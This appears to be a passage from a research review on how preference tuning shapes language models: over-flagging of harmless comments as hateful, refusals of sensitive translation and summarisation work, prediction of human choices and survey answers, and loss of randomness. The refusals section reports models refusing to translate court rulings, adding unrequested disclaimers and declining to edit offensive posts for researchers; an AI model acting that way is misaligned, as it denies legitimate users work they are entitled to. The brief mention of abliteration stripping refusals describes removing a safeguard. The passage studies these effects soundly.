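| Precision | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| Share hateful, in fact | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Share hateful, according to the model | 63% | 19% | 24% |

A platform that deleted every flagged comment would remove most harmless discussion of the group, including posts by its members. A researcher who trusted the labels would report that 63% of comments about the group were hateful, seven times the true figure. The overall false positive rate would not show either problem, because it is 20% with or without the clustering.

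### Harmless comments that models flag

*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested three models on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility indirectly. On two of the three datasets, Mixtral and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had much higher recall than precision, which means they flagged more texts than were hateful. On one dataset, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Harmless texts in these two datasets often named a sensitive group or subject, as in the news item "vandals target black women Maryland home". The over-flagging largely disappeared on the third dataset, where harmless texts did not combine a sensitive group with a sensitive subject. GPT-3.5 was fairly balanced on all three datasets, with a slight tendency to miss hate speech.

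Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, examined how far offensive words explain such errors. They collected comments that human annotators had not labelled as toxic, offensive or hateful:

- 30,000 from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about 50 English-language news sites
- about 29,900 from SBIC, which covers Reddit, Twitter and hate sites
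- about 17,900 from IsHate, which combines hate speech data from several platforms

GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained insults, slurs or profanity. GPT-4o then judged each one in two ways, by answering "yes" or "no" to whether it was toxic and by rating its toxicity from 1 to 5. The published counts give these false positive rates:

| Dataset | Offensive words | Yes/no | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 3 to 5 |
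|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Yes | 48.8% | 17.5% | 75.5% |
| | No | 5.6% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| SBIC | Yes | 35.8% | 18.0% | 60.6% |
| | No | 7.2% | 2.4% | 14.8% |
| IsHate | Yes | 73.2% | 56.7% | 90.3% |
| | No | 7.9% | 3.0% | 19.6% |

Offensive words made a false alarm far more likely in every test. But most harmless comments contain none, so even a low error rate on these comments produces many false alarms. Comments without offensive words accounted for 42% of false alarms on the yes-or-no question and 70% on Civil Comments. Wang and colleagues put the share at roughly half under both methods, but it is 24% if only ratings of 4 or 5 count as toxic, as in their main results.

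Some of these errors may be disagreements over definitions. IsHate labels only hate speech, so an insult that targets no protected group counts as harmless there. The prompt for GPT-4o was about toxicity but didn't define it, which probably explains part of the 73%. One of GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms, "Silence would suit you better", is fairly rude. Others are harder to defend, such as GPT-3.5's flag on "Yes you are."

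### Which topics trigger false alarms

A comment as short as "Yes you are." could come from almost any conversation. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what context models imagine when they flag one. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect harmless comments of fewer than ten words, with no offensive terms, that a model has flagged as toxic.
2. Ask the same model who most likely wrote each comment, and in what situation.
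3. Extract the common topics from these imagined scenarios. This gave 17 topics, and the researchers added eight more on race, gender and political parties.
4. Use a text-similarity model to check whether each topic is closer to the scenario or to the original comment.

A topic's index is the share of comments for which the scenario is closer to the topic than the comment is, minus the share for which the comment is closer. Suppose the scenario is closer to politics for 80% of the comments that the model wrongly flagged. The index for those comments is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the scenario is closer for only 55% of the comments that the model correctly passed, their index is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The contrast of 0.5 means that the model brings in politics more often when it raises a false alarm than when it correctly passes a comment.

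In GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, the contrast was strongly positive for debate, conspiracy and politics, weak for the workplace, healthcare and entertainment, and negative for education. It was also higher for the two political parties than for racial groups or genders. GPT-4 Turbo gave fewer false alarms than the other two models, but its false alarms were more strongly tied to debate, conspiracy and politics.

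This does not show that imagining a political context causes a model to flag a comment, because a comment that sounds quarrelsome could lead the model both to flag it and to imagine a debate. To test for causation, the researchers put a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented:", before each of 5,000 harmless comments. The table shows the models' false positive rates when they rated the comments' toxicity.

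| Discussion and speaker | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something", "someone" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| Workplace, a colleague | 0.74% | 1.34% | 5.02% |
| Politics, a politician | 0.86% | 1.88% | 6.16% |
| Politics, a Democrat | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| Politics, a Republican | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

Context affects the label, but it changed the rate by less than 1.2 percentage points in every case. The speaker seems to matter at least as much as the topic. The last three introductions all mention politics, but naming a Democrat raised the rate only slightly or not at all, while naming a Republican more than doubled it in GPT-3.5.

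### Tests of newer models

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. It labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 18% and a recall of about 92%, close to those of the model in the worked example. Its precision was 82%, compared with 20% in that example, because nearly half of the texts were hateful. A benchmark with this mix makes a classifier look much more precise than it would be on ordinary comments.

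GPT-5-mini also did worse on texts about some groups than others. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75 for texts about Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.96 for Christians. These scores don't show whether the model over-flagged texts about the first two groups or missed hate against them.

In real use, hateful posts are much rarer. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, the model in the worked example would flag about 2,000 of every 10,000 tweets, about 28 of which would be hateful. On the real tweets, GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision.

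Over-flagging varies between models. In *Beyond Hate* (2026), which used posts that combine text and images, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 22% of harmless posts and missed 17% of hateful ones, so it leaned only slightly towards over-flagging. *SubData* (2024) had three models label statements about various groups while playing left-wing and right-wing personas. On average, Llama labelled 49% of the statements as hateful, Mistral 36% and Qwen 20%.

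### Refusals to translate, summarise or edit

Some models refuse to process sensitive text, which is a problem for people who need to work with it. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models to draft translations and summaries of criminal rulings. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a test from 100 passages of public rulings, most of them about sexual offences. They gave five open models 5,200 requests to translate or summarise these passages in German, French, Italian and English. They counted refusals and disclaimers, which are unrequested warnings added to a completed task.

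| Model | Refused summary | Refused translation | Disclaimer on summary | Disclaimer on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Counting only refusals would make Gemma look almost faultless, although it added warnings to more than a quarter of its translations. In court, a comment on how horrific a passage is could influence the reader's view of the case. Given the same passages, Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but 1.9% of those into German.

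On a smaller sample of requests, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the court halved Llama's refusals. *Abliteration* removes the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. It eliminated Llama's refusals on the court passages, but it also made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Some researchers think models should refuse more of this work. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, point to a translators' code of ethics that requires members to turn down material that could harm the public. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts to translate, summarise or use in seven other tasks. On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of the texts when translating, which the researchers count as a failure.

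A faithful translation therefore counts as a success in the Swiss test and a failure in this one. The two standards are compatible because a ruling records a crime, while instructions for making a weapon could help someone commit one. But a model that reacts only to the subject will fail one of the tests. Qwen3, which never refused to translate a ruling, was the second most compliant model in the test by Chu and colleagues. Llama 3 was the least compliant, and its successor, Llama 3.3, refused to translate some of the rulings.

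Refusals also leave gaps in research data. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to edit social media posts and had to drop the offensive ones that the models refused to edit. This keeps refusals from counting as edits, but the remaining posts are milder. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite some toxic comments politely, even after the researchers reworded the prompt. *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) reports that simple requests to clean up and explain hateful memes often led to refusals or filtered replies, so the researchers explicitly told the models to preserve the offensive expressions.

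However, not every refusal reflects over-sensitivity. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 166 texts in the first round, and the stated reason for 103 of these refusals was length.

### Evidence on the cause

Wang and colleagues suggest that the false alarms may come from safety tuning that penalises certain themes too heavily, or from an uneven mix of topics in pretraining data. They didn't test any base models, so they can't separate the two effects. GPT-3.5 was trained with RLHF and did not over-flag implicit hate speech, so preference training does not always have this effect.

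Ordinary classifiers, which learn from labelled examples without preference training, make similar mistakes. Christian and colleagues pointed out that they over-react to the names of groups. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) cites studies in which such classifiers also gave disproportionate toxicity scores to dialect. Tonneau and colleagues examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best ordinary classifiers scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of these were offensive but did not attack a protected group. Other false alarms quoted hate without endorsing it. Classifiers can therefore learn to rely on offensive words and sensitive subjects from labelled data alone.

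The few comparisons of base and tuned models don't settle how tuning affects labelling. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tested how well both kinds detect harmful replies. A tuned model, Granite 3.3 8B, did best overall, labelling about 79% of replies correctly. But the tuned models' prompt included a detailed definition of harm, while the base models' prompt was simpler. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether tuning increased false alarms.

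The evidence is stronger for refusals. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on cultural knowledge, including sensitive questions. Base models rarely refused, and refusals increased with DPO. The average accuracy score on the sensitive questions that models answered was 0.48 for base models, 0.64 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 after DPO. Tuning therefore seems to have suppressed answers without erasing knowledge, although models may also have refused the questions they would have got wrong.

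Preference training could contribute to over-sensitivity in another way. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Global Norm* that RLHF and DPO usually combine many people's judgments into one training signal, although people differ in what they find toxic. Even a model that matched the average rater perfectly would be over-sensitive by some users' standards.

### Reducing the errors

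The simplest remedy is a stricter cut-off. When Wang and colleagues counted only ratings of 4 or 5 as toxic, instead of 3 and above, GPT-4o's false positive rate on Civil Comments fell from 18.0% to 1.7%. They tested only harmless comments, so the result doesn't show how many toxic ones the stricter cut-off would miss. Suppose a stricter cut-off in the worked example lowered the false positive rate from 20% to 2% and recall from 95% to 70%. The model would correctly flag 350 hateful comments and wrongly flag 190 harmless ones, so its precision would rise to 65%, but it would miss 150 hateful comments instead of 25.

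Giving a model more context sometimes makes it better at telling hateful comments from harmless ones, whereas a new cut-off does not. When Mazzoni and Failla gave two decision models examples of earlier moderation decisions, Jev generally became better at distinguishing harmful posts, but Laya often only changed how many posts it flagged. According to *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Llama 3 often labelled harmless text as hate, but made fewer errors on misleading examples when the prompt explained that a statement can be offensive without being hateful.

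Training for the specific task can also help. TweetHate, an ordinary hate speech classifier, matched GPT-5-mini's accuracy of 87% on the texts used by Becker and colleagues, with higher precision (89% compared with 82%). But training can also make a model flag too little. In *Beyond Hate*, a Qwen model trained on simple "hateful" labels wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless posts but missed 58% of hateful ones. More detailed labels, which separated intolerance from rudeness, made the open models' errors more balanced.

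Even a purpose-built classifier can flag harmless text because of its subject. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 flagged as unsafe 18.3% of a set of good medical advice and 48.8% of a set of prudent financial advice. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, flagged nothing in either set.

For rare content such as hate speech, Tonneau and colleagues recommend using a classifier to rank posts and having people decide which to delete. Moderators who reviewed the 320 of every 10,000 tweets that the best ordinary classifiers scored highest would find about half of the 29 hateful ones. This method requires many moderators. In a simulation with the number that Twitter reported in 2023, it prevented only about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets.

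## Predicting what people think and do

Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people. A pollster might ask a model how Republicans would answer a draft question before paying for a real survey, and an economist might have it play the buyer in a simulated market. This takes a different skill from giving good answers, because the model must predict foolish choices, grudges and unpopular opinions about as often as they occur. Raters have little reason to reward answers that show any of these.

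### Human choices in repeated games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this skill with a base–tuned comparison of 120 pairs of open models. (They are a different team from the one that derived the sycophancy rule.) The pairs came from 23 model families and ranged from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game:

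- Bargaining (1,788 decisions): two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value with each round. The person accepts or rejects the offers.
- Persuasion (3,180): over 20 rounds, a seller recommends products that may be good or bad and profits from every sale either way. The person decides whether to buy.
- Negotiation (1,182): a buyer and a seller exchange price offers. The person accepts, rejects, or leaves to trade with someone else.
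- Repeated matrix games (3,900): 195 people played ten rounds of each of two classic games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

The opponents were language models or strategies derived from one, though the participants did not know this for certain.

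To get a prediction, the researchers gave a model the rules, the person's role and everything that had happened so far, followed by the opening of an answer that lacked only the decision. The model did not write anything. The researchers read the probability it gave to each possible decision as the next word. Suppose a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over irrelevant words. The predicted chance of acceptance is then

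0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

For each model, they calculated the correlation between these predictions and the actual decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won.

| Game | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
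| Total | 213 | 22 |

The 120 pairs and four kinds of game allowed 480 possible comparisons. Shapira and colleagues dropped a comparison if either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3. Without these filters, base models won 380 of the 480 comparisons, a smaller share than with them.

No model predicted people's decisions very accurately in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, where every correlation was below 0.5. Some tuned models had negative correlations. In bargaining, the correlation for Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.39 before tuning to −0.27 after it, so the tuned version tended to give acceptance a higher probability when people refused. The median gap in bargaining between untuned and tuned versions was greater for larger models, at 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion parameters and 0.22 for those with under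 3 billion.

Prompt format could have produced this result, because each base model received plain text and each tuned model received its usual chat format. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same format for both. Base models won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. These ratios are lower than the 9.7 to 1 in the main test, so format may explain part of the gap, but base models still won more than 80% of comparisons when the formats matched.

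Changing the instructions made little difference. Across ten wordings of the bargaining and negotiation prompts, base models beat tuned models in 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when the task was to predict what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when the prompt included a description of a selfish player. Tuned models' poor predictions therefore can't be explained only by their treating the question as a request for advice.

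### Where tuned models predicted better

The result reversed for games that people played only once. Shapira and colleagues tested 71 pairs of models on 2,416 such matrix games, with about 93,000 human decisions in total. Tuned models predicted the decisions better, with 4.1 wins for every loss overall and a lead in all 12 types of game.

They also won 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, which involve no opponent. One choice is between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1).

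The same reversal appeared inside the repeated games, where tuned models did better in the first round and much worse afterwards:

| Setting | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, round 1 | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, round 1 | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, round 1 | 23 | 30 |
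| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

Of the three first-round leads, only the one in bargaining was statistically significant.

Shapira and colleagues explain both halves of the result with the social-science distinction between *normative* theories, which describe how people should act, and *descriptive* theories, which describe how they do act. Raters approve of fair and cooperative replies, so tuning shifts a model towards the behaviour people endorse. The model then assigns a lower probability to behaviour that raters dislike, such as bluffing or taking revenge, however often people engage in it.

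In the first round of a game, nobody has yet been cheated or insulted, so people have less reason to depart from sensible play, and a model that predicts sensible play will be accurate. After several rounds, people are responding to how the other player has treated them, so the same prediction becomes less accurate.

The reversal is evidence against the simpler explanation that tuning generally damages a model's ability to predict people. If it did, tuned models should have done worse on lotteries and one-shot games too.

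The researchers also compared predictions for the one-shot games with the *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. People's choices followed the equilibrium fairly closely (a correlation of 0.62). Tuned models' predictions followed it more closely than base models' did (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28).

However, this evidence fits only part of their account. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which raters would be unlikely to reward as fair or cooperative. Tuned models' predictions are closer to this equilibrium, suggesting that they tend to give the textbook answer, which may not be the one people approve of. Shapira and colleagues suggest that tuning may reinforce textbook answers because one-shot games are common in training text.

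The advantage of base models in later rounds may also have little to do with norms. From the second round on, the prompt shows how the same person decided earlier. A base model has learned to continue text as it began, so it can extend a player's habit of turning down low offers. Tuning might weaken this tendency without making the model's predictions follow norms more closely. A prompt without the dialogue history could have helped test this, but too few models gave valid answers to it.

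The one-shot result is less reliable than the others. The paper's appendix lists each model's correlation with human choices in these games, and none is above 0.16. If these figures are right, neither kind of model predicted the choices usefully, and no pair would have passed the 0.3 filter. But the main text reports that 71 pairs passed, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same calculation.

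The lottery figures don't have this problem, and the best models reached correlations of about 0.8. But tuning helped most where the base model was weak. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's correlation from 0.19 to 0.67, while Qwen2.5 72B's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. Tuning may simply have helped the weaker models understand the question.

Each pair differs in all of its post-training, so the study can't say how much of the effect came from human preferences.

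### Whose answers a model gives

Research using opinion surveys had pointed to a similar problem three years earlier. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with the answers of the US public and of 60 groups within it.

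They measured the difference with the *Wasserstein distance*, which counts how much probability would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. For a question with N ordered options,

similarity = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

A model that always picks the most popular answer can score worse than one that gives every option the same probability. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four ordered options, and a model always picks the first. To match people's answers, 30% of its probability would have to move one step, 20% two steps and 10% three steps, for a distance of 1.0 and a similarity of 0.67. A model that gave every option 25% would have a distance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.83.

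OpenAI's RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 behaved much like the first of these models. It typically gave more than 99% of its probability to one option, and on one question its answers implied that over 99% of people approved of Joe Biden. The older base model davinci spread its probability more widely across the options, and its answers were closer to the public's overall.

The tuned model also resembled every ideological group less than davinci, the base model, did. Similarity fell most for very conservative people (from 0.77 to 0.66) and least for liberals (from 0.77 to 0.72). Although the tuned model's political views leaned left, its answers resembled a caricature of liberal opinion more than the range of views that liberals hold.

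The OpenAI models tuned on human feedback expressed opinions closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues note that this resembles the published profile of InstructGPT's labelers, but they could not check who had rated replies for the models they tested. The shift did not occur in every tuned model, as AI21's stayed close to its base models. The comparison between base and tuned models is also not strict, because the companies had published only incomplete descriptions of their models.

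Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group usually helped it represent that group a little better, but did not remove any of the differences in how well the models represented different groups.

### Reactions to the wording of a question

Survey designers might also want a model that stands in for respondents to make the same mistakes people do. If a leading question sways the model as it would sway respondents, the designers can catch the problem before the survey goes out.

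*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions, collecting 50 answers to each question. Some pairs differed in ways known to affect people's answers. For example, people agree more readily with a question that begins "Wouldn't you agree", and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. Other pairs differed only in typos or scrambled letters, which should not affect the answers.

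The base versions of Llama 2 were more likely than the chat versions to react to changes that affect people, especially changes in wording. The pattern reversed for typos and scrambled letters. In the 29 settings where these significantly affected both versions of a model, the chat version reacted more strongly in 23, and its reaction was 81% larger on average. A designer who relied on the chat models could overlook a leading question and overestimate the effect of a spelling mistake.

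The one exception was removing the middle option from a scale. People then tend to move to the mildly positive or mildly negative answers, and the chat models did this more than the base models.

Base models were not reliable stand-ins for people either. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest to human behaviour, but harmless changes still affected its answers on three of the five types of question.

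Tjuatja and colleagues also tested Solar, a version of Llama 2 with instruction tuning but no RLHF, and found that the instruction tuning had no clear effect. That points towards preference training as the cause, but Solar and the chat models were trained on different data. The researchers also took the human reactions from earlier studies rather than asking new respondents the reworded questions.

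### Playing a respondent or estimating percentages

A pollster can have a model answer as each of many individual respondents and count the results, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning affects these two uses differently.

They tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 of Pew's questions about the economy. For the individual answers, the models replied to an interviewer in their own words, as a member of the public or of one of six groups, such as Republicans or Protestants. Another model then sorted the replies into Pew's answer categories, so that a tendency to pick a particular letter or position would not affect the results. The table shows the average distance from the real survey results, so lower is better.

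| Model | Version | Answering as individuals | Estimating percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 0.457 | 0.492 |
| | Tuned | 0.703 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 0.415 | 0.605 |
| | Tuned | 0.573 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| | Tuned | 0.643 | 0.347 |

Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.582. The tuned versions of the two larger models did worse than that when answering as individuals, but easily beat it when estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on estimates, had the lowest and best score, 0.267. Tuned models therefore still contain information about what people think, but their narrowed output hides it when they play a respondent.

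Tuned models also exaggerate group differences when they play members of different groups. Their gaps between groups were about twice as large as in the real survey, while those of base models were about 70% of the real size. A researcher studying political division could therefore greatly overestimate it with a tuned model and somewhat underestimate it with a base model.

In *SimBench*, a larger benchmark, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to personality tests, and tested 45 models. They read base models' predictions from token probabilities and asked tuned models to state percentages, because each kind predicts better with that method. A score of 100 means the predictions match people's answers perfectly, and 0 means they are no better than giving every option equal probability.

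Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 before tuning and 27.6 after. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Small tuned models can be especially poor, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which scored −21.4.

Tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions that divide people. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because tuned models follow the instructions better but concentrate their predictions on too few answers. The same two effects could explain much of the reversal between lotteries and repeated games, even if norms play no special role.

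The distinction also limits what can be concluded from the repeated games. Shapira and colleagues took every prediction from token probabilities, even when the prompt asked what a participant had decided. They did not ask the tuned models to state the percentage of people who would accept an offer, which might have given better predictions.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Another remedy is to train the model on real survey results. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using 3,229 Pew questions and the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, income and religion. The model learned to match the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

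They mainly fine-tuned base models, but they also fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B. They then tested both versions on other Pew questions, many on new topics, and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table again shows the distance from human answers, but on a different scale from the previous table.

| Prediction | Other Pew questions | General Social Survey |
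|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model, before fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model, before fine-tuning | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model, after fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat model, after fine-tuning | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| People resampled from the same survey | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before fine-tuning, the chat model was much further from people's answers than a guess that gave every option equal probability, partly because it gave a high probability to one letter, such as "A". Oh and Demberg found a similar preference for "(B)" in a small Llama 2 chat model, so the large gap partly reflects answer format rather than opinions.

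Fine-tuning on human data removed almost all of the disadvantage that earlier tuning had given this chat model on new Pew questions, which came from the same survey programme as the training data. It only partly reduced the disadvantage on the General Social Survey, a different programme, where the chat model was still 22% further from people's answers than the fine-tuned base model.

The training data also needs to show how people's answers vary. When Suh and colleagues trained the base model on only the most popular answer from each group, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, barely better than before training. When they trained it on the full percentages, the distance was 0.106. The amount of data mattered less, since three models got between 72% and 78% of the full improvement from a random quarter of the questions.

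Fine-tuning also improved predictions for groups that were missing from the training data. The training set did not identify anyone by age, for instance, but the fine-tuned base model predicted each age group's answers better than before. Even the best fine-tuned model, Llama 3 70B, had a distance of 0.094 on the Pew questions, about three times the distance expected from sampling error alone.

Fine-tuning a model on a survey does not always restore the variety of human answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a version of the open model Tulu 3 70B, trained with DPO and then on the World Values Survey, showed no variation on one question where people differed substantially. GPT-4o did the same. On another question, the spread of Tulu's answers was 97% of the human spread, so an average over many questions could hide a complete failure on one.

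Fine-tuning can also start from a base model, which leaves no earlier tuning to undo. Centaur was trained this way on data from psychology experiments, and Suh and colleagues did the same for their main models because earlier work had found that base models predict opinions better. Neither approach has been tested comparably on repeated games, where Shapira and colleagues compared models only as their developers had released them.

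## Randomness, variety and confidence

When tuned models play survey respondents, they concentrate their answers on too few options. The same narrowing appears in tasks that don't involve imitating people, such as picking a random number or writing a poem. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares the base versions of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each. One is Llama-Instruct, Meta's chat version. The other three come from successive stages of Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

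### Random numbers

The researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, but every tuned model answered 7 far too often, as people tend to do. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The chi-squared statistic, which grows as the counts depart from an equal split, was roughly ten times as large for the tuned models as for the base models, or larger. The base models' most common answer was also 7, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing bias.

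Raising the temperature, a setting that spreads out a model's probabilities, did not solve the problem. West and Potts raised it for each small tuned model until its next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, apparently because much of the added randomness went into invalid answers.

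When the researchers asked for ten numbers at once, the models spread their choices much more evenly, and the large Tulu models did so more than the large base model. But the tuned models achieved this by avoiding repeats. A truly random sequence usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none. The most common number of repeats was three for the base models and zero for all the tuned ones.

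### Games that punish predictability

In some games, unpredictability is part of playing well. Suppose a tuned model plays rock 70% of the time in rock paper scissors and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors. An opponent who always plays paper then wins 70% of rounds, ties 15% and loses 15%. If a win is worth one point and a loss minus one, the opponent gains an average of 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55 points a round. Against a player who chose each move at random with equal probability, the same opponent would gain nothing on average.

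West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games against a program that read the model's probabilities and countered the model's most likely move. They also tested hide and seek, in which the program searched whichever of seven hiding places the model was most likely to choose. The table shows wins minus losses per 100 rounds.

| Player | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
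|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The large Llama-Instruct model lost 0.50 points a round at rock paper scissors, almost as much as the player in the example. Tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

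The Tulu rows help separate the effects of the training stages. Fine-tuning lowered the score in all four columns, and DPO lowered it again. Each tuned model received its own chat format and the base models received plain text, so format may explain part of the gap between base and tuned models, but it can't explain the differences among the Tulu versions. Real opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so the losses in ordinary play would probably be smaller.

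### Original poems and pleasant ones

For the creative test, the three largest models (base, Llama-Instruct and full Tulu) wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, people compared pairs from a set of 15 poems, five per model. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks.

The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics and the most pleasant poem on none. People preferred its poem on one topic, Llama-Instruct's on one and Tulu's on two. Their preferences were moderately correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). West and Potts suggest that tuned models tend to write "broadly enjoyable, but perhaps less impactful poetry", and that training on people's preferences may be the reason.

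The test was small, with only about eight comparisons per poem in each task, and the contest counted only the best poem. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, so its typical poem was less popular than its winners suggest.

### Why preference training narrows the output

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty predicts this kind of narrowing because it multiplies each reply's starting probability by an exponential of its reward. For example, if a model starts out playing rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the reward model scores rock just 0.154 points above the other moves, the optimal policy with β = 0.1 plays rock 70% of the time.

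GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a model that fully optimizes the objective will therefore often lose variety, even with perfect data and unlimited computing power. (*Mode collapse* usually means that a model settles on one or a few kinds of output.) In their example, two replies are equally likely at the start and differ in reward by 0.1 points. With β = 0.001, the value Anthropic used in 2022, the better reply becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

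They also examine replies with equal rewards, which are common when training only marks answers right or wrong. At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers is the same as before training, whatever the value of β. If one started out 15 times as likely as the other, it stays 15 times as likely. This explains why training doesn't promote rare correct answers, but not why variety among correct answers would fall.

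GX-Chen and colleagues address this by giving a bonus to rare replies that pass a quality threshold. In the example, a bonus of β × log 15 would make the two correct answers equally likely. They report that the method improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate molecules.

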